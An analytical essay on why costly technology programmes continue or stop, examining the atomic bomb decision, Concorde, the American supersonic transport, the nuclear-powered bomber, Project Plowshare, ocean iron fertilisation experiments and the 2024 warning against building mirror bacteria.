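On 28 December 1942 President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants to make the explosive materials for an atomic bomb. The report he reviewed itemised half a billion dollars in costs, and the total eventually passed two billion, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, but most did not know what they were making, so they could hardly lobby for its use. The few officials who would have to account for the money had the most to lose.

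Congress had funded the bomb project knowing little about it. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Robert Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, called it a "constant problem" to get funds while keeping the project secret. He explained that the money came from army engineering and production budgets, and that officials had described the project to a House subcommittee only in general terms. A week later James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching two billion dollars with no assurance of a working bomb, and that the project would face a relentless investigation if it failed.

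Both men worried about having no bomb to show. Most of the evidence that the money spent also counted in favour of dropping one comes from later recollections. By the spring of 1945, Leo Szilard, a physicist who had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, had begun to question the need for the weapon. In a memorandum that March, quoted in CERN Courier, he complained that people mostly considered the bomb's use in the present war, when its role in later years would probably matter far more. He took his case to Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who flatly refused him, according to the Nuclear Museum. Szilard later recalled that Byrnes had asked how anyone could get Congress to pay for atomic research without showing results for the money already spent.

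The remark depends on Szilard's memory, though it agrees with what Byrnes had told Roosevelt in writing. Byrnes's reasoning was not quite the sunk-cost error, because although the two billion dollars had been spent, an official could reasonably fear the investigation still to come and want the next appropriation. Byrnes also reversed the usual argument about research constituencies by reasoning that using the weapon would help keep the research going.

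General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, wrote in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that the government became more committed to using the bomb as it put in more money and effort. He described President Truman's decision as essentially one of not interfering with existing plans. In 1945, however, he stated the bomb's purpose as winning the war sooner and saving American lives and money (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). In postwar testimony held by the National Security Archive, a witness who was probably Groves cited the country's "tremendous investment", but he was arguing for domestic control of atomic energy and steady further development.

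Some of the project's scientists opposed a surprise attack. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* recounts that in June 1945 a committee at the Chicago laboratory, under the chemist and physicist James Franck, warned that even if the bomb saved lives in the present war, it could lead to an arms race and perhaps to a far more destructive nuclear war. The committee proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place. It also anticipated the argument that taxpayers would demand a return on their money, and replied that the United States had not used its large stocks of poison gas and that the public approved of this. The gas is a good counterexample because the army had already paid for it and had it ready.

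Four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The scientists were therefore divided. The Chicago laboratory had finished most of its wartime work by then, which gave its members more time to think about the consequences and perhaps less reason to want a spectacular result. Because the Chicago scientists' warning was also a political forecast, Truman's advisers could reject it without disputing any of the physics. The July test showed that the bomb worked but provided no evidence about the forecast.

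Many historians think the war is enough to explain the decision to use the bomb. J. Samuel Walker, in *Prompt and Utter Destruction* (1997), includes justifying the project's cost among Truman's motives but puts ending the war quickly first. Barton Bernstein has argued that officials inherited the assumption that they would use the bomb and saw no strong reason to question it. American bombers had already burned a large part of Tokyo with ordinary incendiaries in one night in March 1945, killing perhaps 100,000 people. Leaders who accepted that raid did not need the two billion dollars already spent on the bomb as a reason to destroy a city.

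Truman would very likely have used the bomb even if it had cost a tenth as much, and very likely would not have used it if Japan had surrendered in July. The money spent probably made officials less willing to consider alternatives, but the remaining evidence suggests it had little other effect.

### Concorde and the missing exit

An airliner flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sudden bang. The bang is heard along the whole supersonic part of the route, across a strip tens of miles wide. These airliners also burn a great deal of fuel per passenger. Officials on both sides of the Atlantic knew about these problems before they committed any large sums.

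Britain and France signed a treaty on 29 November 1962 to build Concorde. Article 1 divided the work, the spending and the proceeds equally (Heritage Concorde, *1962 Concorde Treaty*, 1962). A minister confirmed to Parliament that the treaty had no break clause (Hansard, 1973).

The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home on Concorde* (1964) record that the aircraft's cost and usefulness had always been in doubt. The adviser put the cost at £275 million, nearly as much as two Channel Tunnels, and expected the state airline to receive yet another unwelcome and uneconomic aircraft.

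Harold Wilson's Labour government took office that October and inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit. *A Treaty too Far* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) describes how the government tried to cancel several expensive prestige projects, including Concorde. Wilson sent his aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, to Paris. The French broke off diplomatic communication with London, according to the British government's history blog (*Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on*, 2019), and the British gave way, still unconvinced that the aircraft would sell.

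*Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* (Kossoff, 1999) reports from cabinet papers that by 1968 ministers privately thought Concorde an enormously expensive folly. A month before the British prototype flew in 1969, the attorney general advised that France could sue if Britain withdrew, and that there was a "fifty-fifty chance" of unacceptable costs. Tony Benn, the minister responsible, reminded his colleagues that 16,000 people were building the aircraft, half of them in Bristol, where he was an MP. He recommended delaying the decision until the end of the year.

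Labour returned to power in 1974 and again wanted to cancel Concorde, but France again held Britain to the treaty. The aircraft entered service two years later, after the two governments had spent more than a billion pounds developing it. Only the British and French national airlines bought it.

Writers often call the sunk-cost error the "Concorde fallacy", but judging by the cabinet papers, the label fits Britain's decision to stay in the project rather badly. Britain's error, if there was one, was signing a treaty with no way out. When it first tried to leave, in 1964, the first flight was more than four years away and most of the money was still unspent. It stayed because of what would follow if it left: a possible lawsuit, a quarrel with France, whose consent it needed to join the European Economic Community, and unemployment in Bristol. Suppose that France had an even chance of winning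 £200 million in damages. Withdrawal would then have had an expected legal cost of £100 million, and cancelling would have saved money only if finishing the aircraft was going to lose more than that.

### The American airliner

Kennedy announced an American supersonic transport in June 1963, soon after Pan American had taken options on six Concordes. The fullest account of what followed is *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, the physicist who later took part in the test ban debate. They admire the scientists who fought the project, which may bias their account, but they quote extensively from official reports.

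Kennedy was unusually frank with Congress about how the programme might fail. He said the government could redirect or end it if the technical problems proved too hard, the economics were unsatisfactory, or the sonic boom disturbed the public too much. The Stanford Research Institute, which had supplied his market estimates, had already concluded that the aircraft had no economic justification.

Early evidence on the boom came from Oklahoma City, where in 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the programme, had aircraft fly over at supersonic speed eight times a day for five months. The booms raised air pressure by an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot, less than the limit of 1.5 that Kennedy had proposed for cruising flight. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with such booms. More than 15,000 people complained, almost 5,000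 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, and the government paid out $218,000.

If the airliners had crossed the country daily, the 27 per cent would have amounted to millions of people, and the real aircraft was going to be louder. An optimist could still point to the other 73 per cent. The FAA continued to assume in its market forecasts that airlines would fly supersonically over land, and the project's director said in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom.

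The design then moved away from the original limits. Boeing won the contract with a wing that could swing backwards in flight, but the machinery was too heavy. The FAA could accept a less economical aircraft, accept a larger and louder one, or cancel the programme, and it chose the larger aircraft. The planned weight rose from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and the expected boom rose to 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 to thunder at close range. The FAA also chose a powerful engine over a quieter one, although NASA had advised designers in 1960 to consider noise from the start.

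President Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic airliner programme when he took office in 1969. The first, by senior officials, doubted that the aircraft could compete with ordinary jets and reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. The second, by outside experts under Richard Garwin, recommended ending the contracts. Although all three of Kennedy's conditions for stopping or redirecting the programme had now been met, Nixon decided that September to continue. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had advised against further subsidy, but he told a congressman that he was a soldier and would support the president's decision.

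The executive branch, then, was almost entirely unresponsive. The FAA both promoted the aircraft and oversaw it. Boeing's home state, Washington, had two powerful senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, whose committees controlled billions of dollars that other senators wanted for their own states. When 19 senators voted against the project in 1967, Magnuson boasted, "I could have had half of those if I'd needed them."

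### How Congress changed its mind

The opposition began outside the government. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran from home in the evenings. It grew to about 4,000 members. He issued press releases and maps of "bang zones", and compiled a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies.

By 1970 critics of the supersonic transport had learned to present figures in terms people could picture. Garwin told Congress that one supersonic transport would make as much noise on take-off as 50 jumbo jets. New subsonic jets were allowed 108 decibels on the scale that airports used, and the supersonic transport would produce 125. Every ten decibels is a tenfold increase in sound power, so a difference of 17 is a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50. The government sent each member of Congress a map of the subcontracts his state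 could expect. The economist George Eads drew another map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they would get back.

Evidence about the upper atmosphere arrived much later than evidence about noise. The 1969 review mentioned that water vapour from the exhaust might have serious effects, but the subject attracted little attention until May 1970. That month Russell Train, chairman of the president's Council on Environmental Quality, and the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald warned in testimony that 500 supersonic aircraft could greatly increase the water in the stratosphere, destroying some of the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The House approved funding for the project, also in May, by only 176 to 172. In December, after an election campaign in which environmental groups had made the aircraft an issue in many states, the Senate rejected the funding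 by 52 to 41.

A compromise kept the work going until March 1971. Supporters in the Senate tried to answer complaints about noise with a bill to ban supersonic flight over the United States, according to The Press' *Senate to vote on S.S.T* (1971). The ban would have spared voters the noise, but it would also have removed many of the routes the FAA was counting on for sales. On the night before the House vote, Senator William Proxmire said that the aircraft would cause more skin cancer by thinning the ozone, and Nixon telephoned undecided members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*. The House voted the aircraft down by 217 to 204, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971), though other counts differ slightly. Six days later the Senate refused by 51 to 46 to restore the money, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* (1971).

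The best-known ozone argument came too late to affect these votes. The chemist Harold Johnston published his paper on nitrogen oxides from the exhaust in August 1971, and within a few years these gases looked like a more serious problem than the water vapour Train had raised. Primack and von Hippel conclude that noise and pollution made the aircraft a national issue, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money. An aide to Magnuson, who was on the losing side, gave a similar explanation, saying that trading votes works while few people are watching and that too many were watching by December 1970.

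In May 1971 the House voted by 201 to 195 to resume the project, according to Voteview. But Time's *Half a Wing for the SST* reported that by then Boeing had laid off more than 5,000 workers, closed the factory and dispersed its designers. There was therefore much less to defend than there had been two months earlier. The Senate would not agree to resume the project, and in July the House voted for the money to wind it up. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

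The two airliners had similar faults, but Concorde was carried through and the American aircraft was cancelled, partly because of who could stop them. The British cabinet wanted to cancel Concorde, but withdrawing without French consent risked damages. Nixon wanted to continue the American project, but he needed a new appropriation, which a majority in either house of Congress could refuse. Concorde was also further along, having flown in 1969, while Boeing never finished a prototype.

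### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The American air force began funding studies of a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946. A reactor would heat the air passing through the jet engines, so the aircraft could stay up for very long periods without refuelling, but it would need heavy shielding to protect the crew. In 1948 an expert study, the Lexington Report, estimated that the aircraft would take about a billion dollars and fifteen years, and noted that guided missiles might make such a bomber obsolete by then. According to a history published by Idaho National Laboratory, the air force preferred the report's statement that there was a strong probability that some version of nuclear flight could be achieved.

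The American programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft ended in March 1961, after fifteen years and $1,040 million of spending, according to the General Accounting Office's *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*. The air force and the Atomic Energy Commission had each paid about half, and the navy had paid a little. Engineers had run jet engines on nuclear heat on the ground, but nobody had built a prototype aircraft, and the air force now had ballistic missiles.

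The programme had a large constituency. Its contractors employed over 7,000 people on it when it ended, mostly at General Electric in Ohio and Pratt & Whitney in Connecticut, and it had also brought work to Texas, Georgia, Tennessee and Idaho. In eastern Idaho, where General Electric tested its reactors, local leaders realised in the mid-1950s that a change of plan in Washington could shrink their economy. According to Idaho National Laboratory, Senator Henry Dworshak wrote to a colleague in 1956 that people in his state wanted him on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, and he got the seat.

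These patrons could not agree on what the aircraft was for. Between 1952 and 1961 the programme went through eight different sets of aims, from an early demonstration flight to a supersonic weapon system and back to basic reactor research. Contractors built an $8 million test building in Idaho that was used only for storage. They also left a road and two bridges in a Georgia forest, leading to a laboratory that the air force never built.

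The committee held public hearings in July 1959. The air force chief of staff, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric wanted an early flight, even by an aircraft of limited performance. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, opposed them. He wrote that most of the money had been spent on short cuts to early flight and only a small fraction on a reactor that might perform well. After thirteen years, the engineers were still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly". If he was right, the pressure for an early flight had diverted money from the reactor research that might have produced a useful aircraft.

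Defense officials also told the committee that they had no current requirement for a nuclear aircraft. The committee suggested giving the programme to the Atomic Energy Commission to prove that nuclear flight was feasible, so that the Pentagon could then decide whether it had a use for it. This resembles the attitude Jamieson described, that if a technology works, that is a reason to adopt it. Foreign rivalry did not help the aircraft's supporters as much as they hoped. According to Time's *Slow Bird*, when a trade magazine reported that a Soviet nuclear plane was flying over Moscow, the Pentagon was sceptical and prepared to put up with the propaganda.

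President Eisenhower proposed halving the effort in his last budget, and President Kennedy ended it. On 28 March 1961 Kennedy told Congress that it was time to cut back programmes in which "a very dim promise no longer justifies a very large cost". A first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars, and a militarily useful aircraft remained a remote prospect. By this reasoning, the money already spent was no reason to continue. Several manufacturers protested loudly, as Time reported, but without success.

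Kennedy made the cancellation easier to accept by keeping some research on reactors and heat-resistant materials, which he said would use the existing scientific teams. The Atomic Energy Commission had nearly $20 million for this in the next financial year. It was a small version of the bargain that Clinton's officials later made with the weapons laboratories. Two years after the cancellation, when the administration had cut back the air force's B-70 bomber, the supersonic airliner served a similar purpose. It reassured the air force that work on large supersonic aircraft would continue, so a government that compensates one constituency may create another in doing so.

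### What differed between the programmes

| Programme | Other ways to do the job | Main costs of stopping | Harm that voters might notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Invasion, blockade, more bombing | Investigation by Congress; perhaps a longer war | None at home | Used in 1945 |
| Concorde | Subsonic jets | Damages, a quarrel with France, lost jobs | Boom and airport noise | In service in 1976 |
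| American supersonic transport | Subsonic jets | Lost jobs and prestige | Boom and airport noise | Cancelled in 1971 |
| Nuclear aircraft | Missiles and ordinary bombers | Lost jobs | Radiation after a crash | Cancelled in 1961 |

The amount already spent does not distinguish the programmes that were carried through from those that were cancelled. The bomb was the most expensive of the three American programmes, but each of the cancelled aircraft had cost about a billion dollars, and Concorde survived its first crisis when its governments had spent comparatively little on it.

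The number of patrons does not explain why Concorde was carried through and the nuclear aircraft was cancelled. Concorde had two governments behind it, while the nuclear aircraft had three agencies paying for it and the support of a congressional committee. The difference is that a president could overrule all three agencies, but nobody had authority over Britain and France. A second patron protects a programme when neither can leave without the other's consent. When they only share the funding, each can hope that the other will supply the commitment, as the air force and the Atomic Energy Commission seem to have done.

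A rival technology threatens a programme most when both compete for the same budget. Missiles did the nuclear-powered bomber's job sooner, and money spent on the bomber could not be spent on them. Kennedy cancelled the aircraft and requested more Polaris and Minuteman missiles in the same message. The jumbo jet was also superior to the supersonic airliners, but this took longer to affect those programmes because governments paid for development while airlines would have borne the operating losses. In 1945, most officials thought the alternatives to the atomic bomb would be slower and possibly bloodier.

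Noise helped to stop the American airliner because it harmed voters and anyone could hear it. The nuclear aircraft was cancelled without a comparable public controversy over the danger of a crash. The Atomic Energy Commission had nevertheless decided in 1958 that the plane could not make test flights from its Idaho station, and a review group wanted a coastal or island base. Visible harm also does not protect people outside the electorate, such as the inhabitants of Hiroshima, who could not vote against the bomb.

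Both cancelled programmes continued for years after unfavourable findings. The Lexington Report appeared thirteen years before Kennedy's decision, and the Oklahoma City trials ended nearly seven years before the Senate's final votes. The programmes' constituencies were much better at prolonging research than at securing deployment. Prolonged research is expensive, but it is not the failure that critics of geoengineering fear. In both cases, those who stopped the programme did not depend on it: a new president in 1961, and in 1971 a majority of legislators whose states had little to gain.

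Four cases cannot establish how much each of these conditions matters. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so several explanations will fit the same four outcomes. The cases are also famous and have good archives. Adding Project Plowshare, the American attempt to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, or any of the hundreds of smaller programmes that nobody has written about, might change the pattern. Three of the four had an economic or military weakness that officials could recognise without accepting any alarming scientific claim, so they are a poor guide to what happens when the only objection is a danger that specialists predict.

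The outcomes were also less settled than they look in a table. If three senators had changed sides on 24 March 1971, the American airliner would have kept its funding, at least for a time, and historians might now cite it as an example of momentum.

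## Cases in which research gave reasons to stop

Officials could see without specialist help that the two aircraft Washington cancelled were poor value. A technology is harder to stop when only specialists can detect its faults. Three programmes come closer to that situation: an American plan to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives, the proposal to fertilise the ocean with iron so that it absorbs more carbon dioxide, and the attempt to build living cells from mirror-image molecules. In all three, some of the evidence against the technology came from people who worked on it or received funding from its sponsor.

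### A harbour in Alaska

The Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare in June 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. Livermore developed the explosives, and Teller was the programme's best-known promoter. Its first big scheme was Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbour out of the coast near Cape Thompson in north-western Alaska with a row of buried bombs. The original plan called for 2.4 megatons, about 160 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, though the planners later cut this to less than a fifth.

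Hardly anyone needed the harbour proposed under Project Chariot. Sea ice closes that coast for most of the year, and Alaskan businessmen doubted that coal would be exported from it. The US Atomic Energy Commission soon stopped promising a working port and described Chariot as an experiment in excavation. Inupiat people hunted caribou at the site. According to Ground Truth Alaska's *Project Chariot*, the commission planned to move the residents of several villages away for about a year and then resettle them beside the new harbour.

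Biologists at the University of Alaska wanted the area studied before the explosions, and the commission agreed to pay. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the commission's successor, the commission conducted more than 40 environmental studies with other agencies between 1959 and 1962. The summary in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Bioenvironmental Features of the Ogotoruk Creek Area, Cape Thompson, Alaska* shows that the work ranged from weather and soils to the radioactivity in local people's bodies.

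The most troubling finding was that people near Cape Thompson were already taking in unusually large amounts of strontium-90 from weapons tests thousands of miles away. The body treats this radioactive substance like calcium and stores it in bone. Lichens have no roots and take their minerals from rain and dust, so they collected strontium from the fallout. Caribou ate the lichens, people ate the caribou, and the strontium became more concentrated at each step.

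This made the remote site much less reassuring, because even a small amount of fallout could matter a good deal to people who lived on caribou, though it would hardly affect people who bought their food in shops. It did not prove that Chariot would injure anyone, since the commission expected the ground to trap most of the radioactivity.

Two of the scientists, the botanist Leslie Viereck and William Pruitt, who studied the mammals, lost their jobs over the dispute. Both had come to believe that the commission was misrepresenting the biologists' work. Viereck resigned from the project at the end of 1960, telling the university's president that a scientist owed his first allegiance to truth and personal integrity, and the university did not keep him on. He found work with the state's game department, where he was still tracing radioactive material from lichen to caribou to people in *Radioactivity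 Report* (Viereck, 1964). Pruitt protested that his superiors had altered his report, and he eventually made his career in Canada. The university gave both men honorary degrees in 1993.

A pessimist about research constituencies would predict the university's conduct, since it was earning money from the commission's contracts. But it could not keep the findings quiet. Viereck, Pruitt and their friends published their objections in the bulletin of the Alaska Conservation Society, which activists had founded in 1960 partly to fight Chariot. A group of St Louis scientists around the biologist Barry Commoner then brought the story to readers nationwide. The Inupiat of Point Hope, the nearest large village, had opposed the project since 1959, before any food-chain results existed, and in 1961 they wrote to President Kennedy.

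The commission shelved Chariot in August 1962 but never formally cancelled it. The Department of Energy now gives strong public opposition as the reason, while the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Project Chariot Site, Alaska* describes the protests of scientists, conservationists and Inupiat as only part of the cause. The commission also had a technical reason to lose interest, because a test in the Nevada desert that July had already supplied much of the information on excavation that Chariot would have given. The test, called Sedan, used a 104-kiloton device and left a crater about 390 metres across. The commission then took some of the radioactive soil from Sedan to the Alaskan site for an experiment and left it there for thirty years.

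The studies probably did more to make opposition respectable than to create it. In 1959 Washington could easily ignore villagers who objected to losing their hunting grounds, but by 1961 the villagers had allies who could cite the commission's own research.

### Plowshare without Chariot

Plowshare continued for another fifteen years. Only two of its 27 tests had taken place when the commission put Chariot aside. The army's engineers had just set up a group at Livermore to study nuclear excavation, chiefly for a new canal across Central America. They worked on the canal, a far larger project than the Alaskan harbour, throughout the 1960s.

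The partial test ban treaty of 1963 hampered plans to dig a canal with nuclear explosives, because it forbade explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border, which a canal blast could hardly avoid. In 1970 a government commission on the canal advised against relying on nuclear explosives. The engineers' group continued despite this advice, and in 1971 the army reorganised it as the Explosive Excavation Research Laboratory, which could do similar work with ordinary explosives.

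Plowshare meanwhile turned to natural gas. In three projects between 1967 and 1973, one in New Mexico and two in Colorado, it set off nuclear bombs deep underground to crack rock and release the gas. The gas flowed, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody sold it. In 1974 Colorado's voters amended the state constitution to require their approval for any further nuclear explosion there. The programme ended in 1977 without putting any of its techniques into regular use.

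The food-chain finding helped to stop one project, but its supporters moved on to others. Each application failed separately, because of fallout, a treaty, cost or the lack of a buyer.

The Soviet programme suggests how much the politics mattered. Soviet engineers carried out 124 civilian explosions, the last in 1988, to put out burning gas wells, make underground storage chambers and survey the rocks beneath Siberia. They relied on much the same physics as the Americans and had similar problems with contamination. But no Soviet counterpart of the Alaska Conservation Society could publish an unwelcome report, and there was no equivalent of a state vote. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two countries also had different needs, and the Soviet Union had huge territories with few roads.

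### Iron in the ocean

Large areas of the ocean contain plenty of nitrate and phosphate but few algae. In the late 1980s the oceanographer John Martin argued that these areas lacked iron, and joked that he could produce an ice age with half a tanker of it. Iron makes the algae bloom. They take up carbon as they grow, and some of them sink when they die. Carbon that gets below about 1,000 metres should stay out of the atmosphere for a century or more. If animals near the surface eat the algae first, much of the carbon soon returns to the water as carbon dioxide instead of sinking.

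Between 1993 and 2009, scientists added iron to the sea about a dozen times. The iron reliably produced more algae, but it was harder to learn where the carbon went, because many of the experiments ended before the bloom did. The best result came from EIFEX, a five-week experiment in 2004. The German ship Polarstern fertilised the core of an eddy in the Southern Ocean, where the rotating water held the patch together. Smetacek, Arrieta and colleagues (2012) concluded that at least half of the bloom had sunk below 1,000 metres. A substantial share of its carbon reached the deep sea floor, according to innovations-report's *Scientific journal Nature*. EIFEX was the only one of these experiments to detect extra carbon at such depths.

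LOHAFEX, an Indian and German experiment, was meant to follow a bloom from beginning to end. From 26 January to 6 March 2009, the Polarstern stayed with a fertilised patch of about 300 square kilometres in another Southern Ocean eddy. Chlorophyll and the algae's growth both doubled. By one estimate, life in the patch built up a net 250 milligrams of carbon per square metre each day. But only about 75 milligrams a day sank past 100 metres, about the same as in the unfertilised water nearby. The instruments detected no additional carbon sinking as a result of the iron.

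The explanation was a shortage of silicic acid, from which algae called diatoms make their glassy shells. The shells protect diatoms from grazers, and diatoms are known to sink well after a bloom. In the LOHAFEX eddy, earlier natural blooms had used up the silicic acid, so other algae grew, and small crustaceans ate them. The International Polar Year's *Lohafex provides new insights on plankton ecology* adds that the grazing was heaviest on the species that regularly bloom near coasts. Silicic acid is scarce across the northern half of the Southern Ocean, so adding iron there would not remove significant amounts of carbon dioxide, according to the expedition's press release on the German news service idw.

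The scientists who reported this had good professional reasons to want a better result. Victor Smetacek and Wajih Naqvi, who led the expedition, had published a case for larger and longer experiments the year before. Yet the German side publicised the disappointing result within weeks of the ship's return. The scientists' salaries did not depend on iron fertilisation working, since an oceanographer can publish a paper about grazing as easily as one about sinking diatoms. People hoping to sell the technique were less convinced by the result. Someone from the International Emissions Trading Association, which represents businesses in the carbon market, was reluctant to draw conclusions about iron from any one experiment. The objection was self-interested but logically fair, and the EIFEX results published three years later supported it.

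LOHAFEX did not stop the companies. Planktos, an American firm, had planned to spread iron near the Galápagos in 2007 and sell carbon credits for the algae, but environmental groups campaigned against it and investors stayed away. It abandoned the plan in February 2008, eleven months before the LOHAFEX team spread any iron from the Polarstern. A rival, Climos, raised money and wrote a code of conduct but never carried out its trial.

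The main rules also predated the finding. In May 2008 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to allow only small scientific studies in coastal waters. That October the parties to the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, agreed that iron fertilisation should not go ahead except as legitimate research. Similar concerns nearly stopped LOHAFEX itself. In January 2009, after environmental groups and the environment ministry objected, the German research ministry delayed the experiment to have its risks reviewed.

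In 2012, despite the rules, a company owned by a Haida village in British Columbia put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific, hoping to revive the salmon and earn carbon credits. Canadian officials searched its offices the following year. In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make the restrictions legally binding, but a decade later it had not taken effect because far too few countries had accepted it.

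Academic scientists carried out no further iron trials in the open ocean for more than ten years. In 2024, a consortium called Exploring Ocean Iron Solutions, led by Ken Buesseler of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, argued for a new series. It proposed patches of up to 10,000 square kilometres in the north-eastern Pacific, more than thirty times the size of the LOHAFEX patch, and hoped to begin as early as 2026. Its members point out that the earlier experiments mostly tested how iron affects ocean life and were poorly designed for measuring stored carbon. Robotic floats can now follow a bloom long after a ship has to leave.

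Interest in ocean iron fertilisation since LOHAFEX may reflect momentum or good sense. LOHAFEX showed that one kind of water is unsuitable, but EIFEX suggests that another might work. Governments have become much more interested in removing carbon dioxide since 2009, so a modest yield could now seem worthwhile. When research finds that a technology performs badly under certain conditions, people can reasonably reconsider it if the conditions or the alternatives change. It is less clear that they will pay the same attention to possible harm elsewhere in the ocean, such as algae using up nutrients that would have fed life further along the current.

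### The case against mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. An ordinary bacterium cannot evolve into one, because all its large molecules would have to flip at once, so a mirror bacterium will exist only if somebody builds it.

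Chemists made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, and a warning about mirror organisms appeared in *Science* the same year. According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, the warning said that such organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life" and asked people who planned to synthesise life to consider this before they started. The prospect seemed remote, and few people took notice.

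By 2019, creating mirror bacteria seemed closer. That February, about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells, recalled that everybody there thought the idea was cool and that there was no immunologist in the room (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Chinese and German agencies funded work in the field too.

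Mirror molecules are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror bacterium might manufacture them cheaply. According to UC San Diego, Neal Devaraj's university, the foundation gave him and Farren Isaacs $4 million to make mirror DNA, RNA and proteins and to assess the risks and rewards of mirror life. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* mentions a $3 million grant from 2019 for work on mirror cells, which may be the same grant. Some of its recipients later helped write the warning, including Devaraj and Isaacs if so.

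The warning came from outside this group. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work on biosecurity included mirror life. By 2022 Esvelt was worried enough to ask David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to find the mistake in his reasoning. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then recruited people who knew how to build cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the foundation's first grant for mirror-life technologies. Adamala told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself.

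The group published its conclusions in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues first consider nutrition in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow well on nutrients that have no handedness, which are available both in nature and inside animals, so a mirror bacterium might not starve even though other nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it.

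Immune cells recognise invaders largely by fitting their own chiral molecules against the microbe's. Experiments with mirror proteins show that the body has difficulty cutting them into the fragments that trigger an immune response, and does not reliably make antibodies against them. Bacteria constantly get through the skin and gut, and a healthy animal's immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria that got through might multiply instead. They would not need the adaptations that let an ordinary germ attack a particular host, so the same strain might infect people, livestock and crops.

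Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species. They considered making the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but mutation or human error could defeat this safeguard, and anyone who obtained the bacterium could remove the dependence fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people but could not treat whole forests or oceans.

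Nobody has seen any of this happen, and nobody can test the whole argument without making the organism. Some biologists think the danger is exaggerated. For instance, immune systems already cope with sugars that occur in both left- and right-handed forms. AAI (2025), the news service of American immunologists, reported that an immunologist named Perrin thought the analysis neglected the immune system's capacity to respond and the many drugs that might help. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, told Ornes that harm from mirror organisms ranked at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

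Little would be lost by stopping, so the argument for it holds even if the odds are low, and the critics may be right that they are. Chemists can already make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria. Parson's third condition for extreme precaution, good reason to think that the alternative is acceptable, is therefore much easier to meet here than for solar geoengineering. Adamala and colleagues also make the critics' best practical suggestion, which is to do more experiments on how the immune system handles mirror molecules.

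### What they gave up, and what the rules now say

The signers gave up a long-term goal that some of them had held for years. Glass told Ornes that he began to feel ill as he realised where two decades of his work might be leading. But Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on most research into mirror proteins and nucleic acids, and they want most work on synthetic cells to continue. They would ban attempts to build a mirror bacterium and a few late steps toward it, such as making a complete set of mirror genes.

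Researchers whose work is closer to that boundary see it differently. Adamala would stop before mirror ribosomes, the machinery that assembles proteins, because a self-copying cell could follow fairly quickly. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes large mirror molecules, thinks mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. Both may be sincere, and either may be right, but they disagree most sharply at the point where restrictions would start to force someone to give up an active research programme.

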